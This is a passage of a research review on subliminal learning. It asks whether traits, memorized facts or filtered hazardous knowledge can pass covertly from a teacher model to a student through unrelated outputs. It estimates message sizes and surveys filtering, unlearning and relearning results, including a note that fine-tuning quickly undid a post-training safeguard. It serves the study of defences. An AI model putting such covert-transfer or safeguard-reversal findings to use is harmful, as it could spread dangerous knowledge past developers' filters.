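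These tests also suggest that the student did more than learn to guess higher, which could have helped because Qwen tends to guess too low. Two of the prompts warned Qwen about undercounting, and one of them also said that the count was often between 3 and 9, but neither beat 29.8%. However, all the prompts required Qwen to answer with just the number, so the tests don't show how well it would count if it could write out the letters first.

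When the prompt described the random network's architecture but not its weights, Qwen's average error was 12.3, more than twice the error from always answering with the average output. With 128 examples in the prompt, the error fell to 5.59, still slightly worse than that baseline. Those examples contain up to 2,900 bits about the function. We estimate that an ordinary linear fit to them would reach an R² of about 0.24, so the prompt contained useful information that Qwen could not extract by reading.

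A steering vector is a stronger test, because training can adjust each of its entries. Dubiński and colleagues trained one vector of 2,048 numbers for each task and added it at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. Each vector was trained on the task's correct answers, which the student never saw. The vector for the random network matched the student only on familiar inputs. The table gives the R² for each kind of input.

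| Inputs | Vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

When the inputs fell between whole numbers, the student and the teacher each kept 76% of their original score, while the vector kept 28%. So the student's knowledge seems to have the same form as the teacher's, only weaker. The vector apparently encodes a different solution that works mainly on the kind of input it was trained on.

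The result for letter counting was similar. The vector reached 48.8%, between the weaker and stronger students. The teacher's training didn't include questions with answers from 11 to 15. On those, the stronger student got 11.1% right, compared with 0.1% for the original Qwen and none for the vector.

These comparisons rule out the simplest version of the selection account, in which the data strengthens one existing direction in the model, but they don't show that the message was long. A change spread over many layers can be hard to express as a prompt or a single vector and still take few bits to specify, if the model already contains most of what it needs. Vectors at several layers, or at every token, might also have done better than the one tested. Blank and colleagues, who proposed the steering-vector account, say they don't claim it explains all subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues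 found a limit to it even for animal preferences. Once they knew how strong a teacher's preference was, measuring how readily a model responds to steering vectors hardly improved their predictions of transfer.

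## Memorized labels recovered from a teacher's full probabilities

Unlike the random network in the last set of experiments, arbitrary facts such as phone book entries have no pattern for a student to learn, so memorizing a thousand entries doesn't help predict the next one. Encoding N independent facts, each with c equally likely values, takes N · log2(c) bits, and a shared base model can't shorten the message unless it already contains the facts.

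Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a student can acquire such facts from a teacher without training on them. Their experiments share a basic design:

1. They give each input a label and train a teacher until it has memorized the pairs.
2. They divide the pairs into two sets. A student trains on the inputs in one set and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible label.
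3. They test the student on the held-out set, which the teacher memorized but the student never saw.

If the labels are random, the correct labels in the first set contain zero bits about the labels in the held-out set. Held-out accuracy clearly above chance must therefore come from the teacher's probabilities.

### From points on a plane to GPT-2

In the simplest experiment, the inputs were points on a plane, each with one of three random labels. Students trained on 60% of the points. Those that saw only the correct labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, close to chance, while those that saw the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. With 20 possible labels and a larger network, the figures were about 6% and 66%.

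In two dimensions, for example, the teacher divides the plane into regions with one label each. For a point near the edge of its region, the teacher also gives some probability to the label of the region across the border, so the student can learn that label even if it has never seen a point there.

The second experiment used addition modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The teacher, a single-layer transformer, trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Networks of this kind first memorize their examples and learn the rule much later, so Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training some teachers before they had learned it.

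These labels do follow a rule, so a student could in principle get held-out pairs right by learning to add. Accuracy on pairs that neither model had trained on is a check for this. Students that saw enough of an early-stopped teacher's probabilities answered every held-out pair correctly. On the pairs new to both models, they only matched the teacher's poor accuracy, even though they had trained five times as long as it had, so they had recovered its memorized answers without learning addition.

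The third experiment used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. There were 6,000 inputs, each a sequence of three random numbers with one of 1,000 random labels. The teacher and student both started from the pretrained GPT-2, with an added output layer for the labels. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Share of facts the student saw | Held-out facts | Right answers | Bits about held-out facts, at least |
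|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21.3% | 6,600 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52.4% | 12,700 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65.2% | 6,700 |

The values in the last column come from applying Fano's inequality to each held-out fact and adding up the results, which is valid because the labels are independent. The total peaks in the middle row, at 12,700 bits (about 1.6 kilobytes), because a student that sees more facts has fewer left to recover.

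This amount differs in kind from the bits that selected a favourite animal or the French rule. GPT-2 had no existing link between a random sequence and its random label, so the probabilities had to supply that link. The student in the first row trained on a very large source, 1,200 lists of 1,000 probabilities, which take 19 million bits at 16 bits each.

An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), also found leakage when students matched the similarities between a teacher's internal representations, and when the inputs were real but their labels were randomized.

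### Counting equations and unknowns

A teacher with only two weights shows why a few probabilities can reveal facts about other inputs. It multiplies the two numbers in each input by its weights, 3 and −2, and adds the results to get a logit z. It answers "yes" if z is positive, and its probability for "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−z). It has memorized four facts:

| Input | Logit | Probability of "yes" | Memorized label |
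|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 2) | −1 | 27% | no |
| B = (2, 1) | 4 | 98% | yes |
| C = (1, 1) | 1 | 73% | yes |
| D = (−3, −4) | −1 | 27% | no |

Suppose the student sees the exact probabilities for A and B. It can convert them back to logits, which gives two equations for the unknown weights:

w₁ + 2w₂ = −1
2w₁ + w₂ = 4

The only solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. The student now has all of the teacher's weights and can compute the labels of C and D. If it had received only the labels "no" and "yes" for A and B, weights of 2 and −3 would have fitted equally well, but they give the wrong labels for both C and D.

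The same count works for a teacher with d weights that has memorized n random yes-or-no labels. This kind of model is called logistic regression. A student that sees the logits for a fraction ρ of the inputs has ρn equations for d unknowns. For random inputs, the equations have a single solution once ρn reaches d. Behrens and Zdeborová write α for the ratio n/d, so the identifiability threshold is

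α ≥ 1/ρ

There is also a limit on how much the teacher can memorize. A label tells us only which side of zero the logit must fall on, so it restricts the weights less than an equation does. Thomas Cover counted the labelings that such a teacher can fit. For inputs in general position, the share of all possible labelings is the same as the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When d is large, this probability falls abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around n = 2d. The teacher can therefore memorize random labels only up to

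α ≤ 2

which is two bits per weight. Full recovery of memorized facts requires both conditions, so the student must see at least half of them. In experiments with 1,600 weights and ρ = 0.8, the measured thresholds were 1.26 for identifiability and 1.96 for capacity, close to the predicted 1.25 and 2.

Suppose a teacher with 1,600 weights memorizes 3,000 labels. A student needs the teacher's logits for 1,600 of the inputs to recover the other 1,400 labels, or 1,400 bits. With fewer logits, many sets of weights fit, but the student can still predict the remaining labels better than chance because the logits partly determine the teacher's weights.

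When there are many possible labels, a student of a linear teacher may need to see only a small share of the teacher's facts. With c labels, the teacher has about c times as many weights, but each list of probabilities also gives about c times as many equations, so about d inputs are still enough. The number of facts the teacher can memorize grows roughly as cd/log(c), since each label takes log2(c) bits and each weight can hold only a limited number of bits. Behrens and Zdeborová measured thresholds that scale this way.

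For networks with a hidden layer, counting gives only a minimum for how many lists of probabilities a student needs to recover its teacher. One such teacher had about 550,000 weights and had memorized 100,000 inputs, each with one of 100 random labels. Counting suggests that about 5,600 lists might determine those weights. In practice, students that saw 32,500 of 50,000 memorized inputs did not recover their teacher. When a student saw 65,000 of 100,000, its accuracy on the other 35,000 suddenly jumped to 100% during training. The labels for those 35,000 inputs hold about 230,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes.

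The jump suggests two ways to fit the probabilities. The student can memorize the lists it has seen, which reveals a little about other inputs, or it can reproduce the teacher's function, which recovers all the memorized labels. Gradient descent found the second solution only when the first no longer worked well. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* links perfect recovery to logistic models and networks with a single hidden layer, but the GPT-2 students never reached it.

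Recovering memorized labels depends heavily on the teacher's small probabilities. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each list to zero, students that would have recovered the teacher did much worse. They also found that students could recognize held-out examples of a label even after all examples of it were removed from the training set. But when they kept those examples and deleted the label's probability from the lists for all other examples, accuracy on that label collapsed. A student that sees only the few most likely tokens, as many commercial interfaces allow, would probably recover far fewer facts.

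### Label temperature

Leakage depends strongly on the label temperature τ, the number that divides the teacher's logits to make the training targets. The table shows this effect for a teacher with three possible labels.

| Teacher's logit | Target at τ = 1 | Target at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.034% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.0045% | 20% |

With exact arithmetic, both columns contain the same information, because τ times the logarithm of the ratio of two targets equals the difference between their logits. But gradient descent makes better use of the τ = 10 column, because the gradient on each logit is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the target. A student that confuses the second and third labels is off by a few hundredths of a percent at τ = 1, which hardly changes the loss, but by several percentage points at τ = 10. At very high τ, the loss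 is approximately the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's, so every label counts equally.

At a temperature of τ = 0.1 in the modular-addition experiment, the targets were almost pure labels, and the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had. Some students eventually learned to add, although their teacher could not. A temperature that is too high also hurts, because the target probabilities become nearly equal, and rounding and imperfect training obscure the differences between them.

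A shuffling test supports this explanation. Behrens and Zdeborová swapped the lists of probabilities among inputs with the same label, so the most likely label stayed correct but the rest of the list belonged to another input. The shuffled lists give contradictory equations, though the labels alone remain easy to fit. The amount of shuffled data a student could fit varied with the label temperature, between the identifiability threshold and the teacher's capacity, so the temperature seems to determine whether students fit the labels or the whole function.

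Label temperature and sampling temperature both divide the teacher's logits, but they have different effects. Sampling temperature divides them before the software draws a token, which changes the text the teacher writes, but the student still sees one token per position. A high label temperature leaves the text unchanged and gives the teacher's less likely alternatives more weight in training. Someone who has only the text can't apply a label temperature.

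### Memorized text in larger language models

Recovery of facts has been much weaker in larger models trained on natural text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on one million web texts, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same texts to match the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers counted a text as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

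The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that a model of the student's size did not memorize when trained on them directly. The student inherited 18 of them, or 0.9%. At the teacher's average loss on web text, 50 tokens take about 200 bits, so the 18 texts amount to at most a few thousand bits. The student had also trained on these texts, so this test is easier than one with held-out facts.

The difference in size between student and teacher probably explains part of the contrast with the small networks. Behrens and Zdeborová mostly used students with the same architecture as the teacher, and such students can copy the teacher exactly. A student with about an eighth of the teacher's parameters has to approximate, and Borkar and colleagues found that it mostly kept easily compressed texts that models of its size memorize anyway.

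They also removed the 706 texts that the student had memorized and trained a new student on the rest, with the same teacher. The new student memorized only four texts, none of which the first student had memorized. If the count covers the removed texts, as it seems to, none of them leaked through the probabilities for other texts. However, Mäcking and Regneri (2026) report in *Investigating Memorization in Language Models Trained via Knowledge Distillation* that teachers can pass on memorized content even if the student's data doesn't contain it. They also report that distillation on different data substantially reduces memorization overall.

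A higher label temperature reduced memorization in Borkar and colleagues' experiments, but it helped students recover held-out random labels. The web texts in Borkar and colleagues' experiments contained the memorized words, so the student could learn them from the high probability the teacher gave the next token, which a higher temperature lowers. Held-out labels never appear in the student's data, so the student can infer them only from the rest of the list, which is easier to learn at a higher temperature.

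A student trained on the tokens of the teacher's most likely continuations inherited 50 of the teacher's memorized texts, compared with 18 for the student trained on probabilities. When prompted with the start of a memorized text, the teacher often wrote out the rest, so the tokens contained those facts explicitly. The result therefore doesn't show that tokens carry hidden facts better than probabilities do.

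### Facts, skills and unrelated inputs

The experiments with random labels differ from subliminal learning in two ways. First, the student's inputs came from the same distribution as the facts it had to recover, so a GPT-2 student tested on three-number sequences also trained on three-number sequences. Second, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. Steering vectors were also far easier to recover from probabilities than from sampled tokens.

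For a linear teacher, the first difference wouldn't matter. Its logits for any d independent inputs determine its weights, so the student could learn as well from random noise as from the memorized inputs. In a deeper network, though, the outputs for unrelated inputs may barely depend on the weights that store the facts.

The closest tests with unrelated inputs use the kind of handwritten-digit classifier described earlier, where a student copies a few meaningless extra outputs from a teacher. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) used a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs. They trained the teacher on labeled digits. The student started from the same initial weights and was trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs. It recognized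 54.3% of real digits, compared with 94.3% for the teacher and 10% for random guessing.

The student's accuracy rose with the number of extra outputs, then levelled off near 92.6% once there were about 256, half the hidden width. Chauhan and Shah consider this consistent with a limit from linear algebra. Each extra output is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in the last hidden layer, so it gives one equation about them. After a certain number, further outputs add little new information.

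The student may also have lacked information that more extra outputs couldn't supply. The weights connecting the last hidden layer to the ten digit outputs don't affect the extra outputs, so the student kept their initial values, while the teacher's changed during training. The student could still recognize digits because it shared the teacher's starting point, which made the initial weights good enough. But a random fact stored only in these weights would not affect the student's data.

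The student needed to share the teacher's starting weights. When Chauhan and Shah gave the student a new random output layer, its accuracy fell to chance. When they trained it to match the averaged extra outputs of five teachers with different starting weights, it reached only 19.8% accuracy. On real digits, those averaged outputs still held about 1.84 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit, the same as one teacher's outputs. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the amount of information can't explain the transfer. However, their figure measures how much the outputs reveal about the digit in one image. They didn't measure how much the noise data reveals about a teacher's weights.

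Language models typically have 6 to 32 times as many possible tokens as hidden dimensions, far above the ratio of one half at which the digit students levelled off. Chauhan and Shah say this is consistent with a channel that isn't limited by capacity at that scale. They caution that this is an extrapolation from a small network, that they did not measure saturation in a transformer, and that features such as normalization layers could change the bottleneck. The comparison also applies only if the student receives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The students of the French rule received them for only 29 tokens, which would give a ratio below 0.01 in a model with 3,584 hidden dimensions.

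Recognizing digits is also a skill with a pattern, so a student with an approximate copy of the teacher's hidden layers can do well. An approximate copy is less likely to reproduce an arbitrary association. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* tests this with a teacher that learned to classify digits correctly but to swap the labels "trouser" and "sandal" in pictures of clothing. The student started from a model without the swap and matched only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs on digit images. A very narrow classical network, with four hidden neurons, passed on the swap at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider ones passed on less. Two convolutional networks, a more common design for images, passed on almost none of it. By contrast, when students of classical networks matched six extra outputs on random noise, they recovered nearly all of the teacher's skill with digits.

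## How many bits a body of hazardous procedures would take

Memorized labels are a better guide than mathematical skill to how many bits hazardous procedures would take, because these procedures depend partly on particulars that nobody can work out from general principles. The message has to include each of those particulars, but we can estimate its size without knowing its contents. Estimates based on the length of the text, the answers to test questions, and the space in a model's weights differ because they measure different things.

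### The compressed length of a handbook

A language model can compress text with arithmetic coding, which uses about log2(1/p) bits for a token of probability p. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure the information in a text by adding up these negative log-likelihoods over its tokens. The total is the number of bits that a receiver with the same model needs to reconstruct the text exactly.

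For hazardous procedures, the receiver is a model that lacks the knowledge. Suppose the procedures fill a handbook of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, and encoding it for such a model takes 2 bits per token on average. The handbook takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The length and the bits per token are both assumptions, so the table varies each by a factor of ten in both directions.

| Length of the handbook | 0.2 bits per token | 2 bits per token | 20 bits per token |
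|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2,000 bits | 20,000 bits | 200,000 bits |
| 100,000 tokens | 20,000 bits | 200,000 bits | 2 million bits |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 200,000 bits | 2 million bits | 20 million bits |

The last column is too high for any real text, since even a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only 17.2 bits. Two bits per token is more realistic and may be a little low. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher described earlier averaged about 4 bits per token on ordinary web text. Newer models predict text better, but a model without the relevant knowledge would predict the handbook less well than text about familiar subjects.

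An animal preference takes 4 to 6 bits, so 200,000 bits is about 30,000 to 50,000 times as much. Even the smallest figure in the table, 2,000 bits, is more than 300 times as much as a preference. These ratios compare message lengths, and the French rule suggests that the amount of carrier data needed may not grow in proportion to length.

Some of the 200,000 bits specify only the handbook's wording, and a reader could carry out the same procedures from different sentences. Morris and colleagues' definition of memorization suggests a way to remove these bits. They take the code length of a text under a reference model and subtract its code length when a second model is also available. If the reference is the filtered student and the second model is the unfiltered teacher, the difference is the information about the handbook that the teacher contains and the student lacks. Arbitrary wording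 takes about the same number of bits to encode with either model, so it largely cancels out.

No one has published this difference for hazardous text, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give one for medicine in *DETER*. They pretrained small models on web text with medical documents removed, and at regular intervals also trained the models to predict such documents worse. In one comparison, a 113-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers was 0.47 nats (0.68 bits) per token higher than an unfiltered model's. Over 100,000 tokens, that would be 68,000 bits, about a third of the original estimate and still more than 10,000 times as many as a preference takes.

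The true figure could be lower, because part of this gap comes from the training against medical text, and filtering alone would probably produce a smaller gap. It could also be higher, because even an unfiltered model with only 113 million parameters contains little medical knowledge, and a large teacher would have much more to pass on.

### What a filtered student already knows

A handbook also contains much ordinary science, which the student may already know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter for dual-use biology removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Scores on general tests hardly changed, but scores on the removed topics fell to chance in one of the two test formats.

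Filtering can remove one subject and leave closely related ones mostly intact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data and tried to keep biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, some on data without medical documents and others on data with only the medical tokens removed. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left other subjects unaffected.

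A code length computed from the filtered student's own probabilities already excludes this general knowledge. A sentence about ordinary laboratory practice takes few bits because the student can predict most of it. We would need to subtract general knowledge separately only if we counted facts instead. For example, 10,000 statements of 20 bits each would also take 200,000 bits. If general science supplied half of the statements, 100,000 bits would remain, and if it supplied nine tenths, 20,000 would remain.

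The right fraction is hard to determine, partly because some facts follow from others. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for 2^100, which it doesn't need to have memorized if it can multiply. Similarly, a student with a good grasp of general science could derive some steps of a procedure it has never read, and those steps would take no bits. A student that reasons better could derive more of the steps, so the same handbook would take fewer bits to convey to it.

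Filters also miss some material. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in otherwise English documents. They estimate a filter's effect by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model does. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, while removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. The knowledge a student still lacks therefore depends strongly on how the developer filtered the data.

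A student may know a field's vocabulary without knowing how the terms relate. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could use medical words from a question, but almost always used them wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. In a message to such a student, the words themselves would take few bits, and most of the bits would have to specify how the words relate.

By contrast, a filtered student can use facts that someone gives it openly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so they mainly lacked the facts.

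A student that received all 200,000 bits would have the text of the procedures but might still be unable to carry them out, because they may also require practical skill. A recipe may say to knead dough until it feels right, but a baker learns what that means by handling dough. Such tacit knowledge may be missing from the handbook and the teacher's training data, and therefore from anything the teacher writes.

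### What test answers can measure

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The right answer to a question with four equally likely options provides 2 bits. O'Brien and colleagues used two versions of WMDP-Bio, a public biology benchmark that tests harmless knowledge related to dangerous topics. One version has 868 questions, so its answers contain at most 1,736 bits. The other has 1,076, for at most 2,152 bits. Both totals are about 1% of the handbook's 200,000 bits.

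A benchmark contains only a sample of a field's knowledge, so a low total doesn't show that the whole field takes few bits to specify. The multiple-choice format also lowers the total, because picking the right answer from four options takes only 2 bits. If an open question has 1,000 plausible answers, specifying the right one takes about 10 bits.

Getting a whole procedure right is also harder than scoring well on a test. If a procedure has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole procedure right only 0.6% of the time. The same model would score 95% on a test. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their benchmark doesn't directly measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may also require skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

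But test scores can also overstate how much knowledge a model has. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original benchmark right. Random guessing gets 25%, and they trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. A student could therefore make up 84% of the difference between guessing and the unfiltered model without learning any biology. Choosing this rule from a thousand possible test-taking habits takes only 10 bits, so carrier data might well convey it.

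O'Brien and colleagues designed the two versions of the benchmark to make such shortcuts less useful. For the first, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together. A test of whether a student has acquired hazardous knowledge from unrelated text would need similar precautions, because even a large increase in an ordinary multiple-choice score could come from a few bits about how to guess.

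### Storage in a model's weights

The weights of a language model can hold far more than 200,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store per parameter. They invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers, and wrote short biographies of them in many wordings. They trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. Each person's attributes take about 48 bits, so the handbook takes about as many bits as the attributes of 4,200 people.

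The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size and shape. They had to see each fact about 1,000 times during training to reach this level, and with 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The figure refers to usable facts rather than memorized sentences, since Allen-Zhu and Li say such a model can also answer questions about the people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

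Morris and colleagues obtained a higher figure by training small GPT-2-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. They then measured how much shorter the strings became when the trained model compressed them. As they added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

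Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting a string, even if the model couldn't reproduce it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to attach each fact to the right name and recognize it in varying sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but other kinds of data can give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter when transformers memorized random labels.

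| Storage rate | What the models stored | Parameters needed for 200,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per parameter | Random token strings | 56,000 |
| 2 bits per parameter | Facts seen 1,000 times | 100,000 |
| 1 bit per parameter | Facts seen 100 times | 200,000 |
| 0.78 bits per parameter | Random labels | 256,000 |

Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the 20 million parameters of a rank-8 LoRA for Qwen could hold 78 handbooks of this size. All these rates come from models trained from scratch, and a small adapter on a frozen model may store less per parameter. But its rate would have to be dozens of times lower before one handbook no longer fit.

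How often the student is trained on a fact, and how much other data it is trained on, matters more. Training on the whole handbook 1,000 times would take 100 million tokens, although a pretrained model may need fewer repetitions. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed their biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. This reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. The facts appeared openly in the training data in these experiments, whereas they don't appear at all in carrier data.

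### How much relevant text a filtered model needs

Relearning experiments measure how much data it takes to restore missing knowledge by teaching it directly. Researchers fine-tune a filtered model on text from the removed subject and record how much it needs to match an unfiltered one, an amount that varies greatly between experiments.

| Study | Filtered model | What the filter removed | Relevant text | Test |
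|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Medical documents | 0.10 million tokens | Loss on medical papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens | 0.23 million tokens | Loss on medical papers |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology articles | 85 million tokens | Loss on biology articles |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology and related articles | 92 million tokens | Loss on biology articles |
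| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology documents | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | Multiple-choice questions |

Much of the difference between the first two studies probably comes from the baseline. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, not from the collection of medical papers they used for the test. The filtered model then trained on papers from that collection. It could lower its loss just by learning the style of these papers, so it may have matched the unfiltered model's average loss while still lacking many facts that the unfiltered model knew.

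*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) left less room for this shortcut. Its models trained on the English Wikipedia, so the filtered model had to match an unfiltered baseline that had already learned both the style and the content of biology articles like those in the test. Its filter also removed all of biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's removed medicine but kept much of the underlying biology.

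The figure of 0.10 million tokens happens to equal the length of the hypothetical handbook, but this doesn't confirm the estimate of 200,000 bits. The figure measures how much text brought the average loss down to a certain level, not whether the model could answer questions about that text. Glarou and Jaggi also warn that results for medicine in models of up to a billion parameters may not hold for dangerous subjects in larger models.

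O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge more directly. They fine-tuned their filtered models for two passes over 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The documents contain about 150 million tokens, or 300 million bits at 2 bits per token. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, even though perfect answers to either version of the test would contain little more than 2,000 bits. A model evidently has to train on far more text about a subject than one would expect from the number of bits in the answers.

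A handbook written to teach the answers might have worked faster than this collection. O'Brien and colleagues expect the supply of good text to be a bottleneck for anyone trying to restore such knowledge. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

These results apply to a student that never learned the material, not to one that learned it and then had it suppressed. Shilov and colleagues also tested a model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining. This model needed 13 million tokens to regain its original performance, compared with 85 million for the model trained without biology articles.

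O'Brien and colleagues found a similar difference with text unrelated to biology. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining, but it brought no improvement in the filtered models. A suppressed student still has the relevant entry in its codebook, so a short message might bring it back into use. No teacher with hazardous knowledge wrote those articles, so the experiment doesn't test subliminal learning, but it shows that the filtered models' ignorance wasn't easy to undo.

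### Different pretraining data, different codebooks

The estimate so far assumes that the student decodes the teacher's message perfectly. But an unfiltered teacher and a filtered student have different weights because they were pretrained on different data. Subliminal learning largely depends on the two models having similar weights, so the student would recover less of the message.

Tang and colleagues repeated their tests of transfer between different models using OLMo-1B, and also varied the pretraining corpus. The last column of the table covers only students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

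| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not the corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Corpus, but not the starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

When teacher and student had the same starting weights but had trained on different corpora, the median gain was less than a quarter of the median for the same model. The medians understate the loss because they exclude students that failed to beat every control, which were much more common when the corpora differed. With different corpora, sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage.

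A filtered corpus usually has more in common with the original than two unrelated corpora have with each other. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter kept more than 90% of the documents, so a filtered student might share more of its teacher's codebook than the OLMo students did. But even small differences in pretraining can matter. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models that had the same starting weights and saw the same data in a different order, the median gain among successful students was 6.0 points, compared with 35 when teacher and student were the same model. Removing documents also changes the order in which a model sees the rest, unless the developer prevents it.

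For hazardous knowledge, the mismatch is worse than for animals. Any large corpus mentions dogs and elephants, so both models represent them, even if differently. For the handbook, the filtered student may have no representation that corresponds to the teacher's. Rathi and Radford tested something close to this by training simple classifiers on their models' internal activations. On filtered models, the classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as on unfiltered ones, but they had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

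A short message could perhaps point such a student towards medicine in general, but not to a particular treatment that it doesn't represent.

Differences in pretraining hinder transfer less when students train on the teacher's probabilities, at least for preferences. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary web text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then passed between models with different starting weights, data orders or corpora, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

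Part of the reason is that the probabilities can reveal the trait's name, even where neither model writes it. Tang and colleagues tested this by training students on only the teacher's most likely tokens, then leaving animal names out of the loss. The effect shrank sharply, even when teacher and student came from the same model. Without the names, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

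## Whether more data, temperature or sampling choices could close the gap

The table lists seven messages, with the length of each and the data that students received. The entropy figures are upper limits, based on at most 100 bits for a row of numbers and an assumed 1 bit per token of text, with 30 tokens in a word list and 100 in an ordinary answer. A dash marks students that trained on probabilities, which contain more information than the sampled tokens.

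| Message | Bits needed | Training target | Rows | Raw entropy, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for cats | 4 to 6 | Sampled tokens | 26,000 | 2.6 million bits | "Cat" in 87% of answers |
| Steering vector | 12,000 for a close copy | Probabilities | 500 | – | Almost exact copy |
| Steering vector | 12,000 for a close copy | Sampled tokens | 16,000 | 1.6 million bits | Much poorer copy |
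| French after a female name | 16 | Probabilities | 90,000 | – | French in 23.5% of answers |
| French after a female name | 16 | Sampled tokens | 4.5 million | 450 million bits | French in 8.5% to 17.0% |
| New skill (random network) | 3,360 | Probabilities | 260,000 | – | R² of 0.38 |
| New skill (random network) | 3,360 | Sampled tokens | 260,000 | 8.5 million bits | R² of 0.00 |
| Improved skill (letter counting) | Unknown, probably few | Sampled tokens | 11,000 | 1.1 million bits | Accuracy up from 27.3% to 59.8% |
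| 3,000 memorized labels | 30,000 | Probabilities | 3,000 | – | 52.4% right |
| Hazardous procedures | 200,000 | No experiment | – | – | – |

The cat result comes from Feng and colleagues, the memorized labels from Behrens and Zdeborová, the steering vectors from Chen and colleagues, and the other results from Dubiński and colleagues.

Each sampled-token dataset for which we can estimate the message length had at least a hundred times as much raw entropy as the message needed, so limited token capacity doesn't explain any of the failures. Conveying a longer message would require more rows, more signal in each row, or a student that extracts more of that signal.

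### Fresh rows and repeated rows

More data helps only if the number of rows limits the transfer. Nief and colleagues argue that the training method matters more. When they trained Qwen students on 10,000 rows at different LoRA ranks, transfer rose with rank and then fell. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

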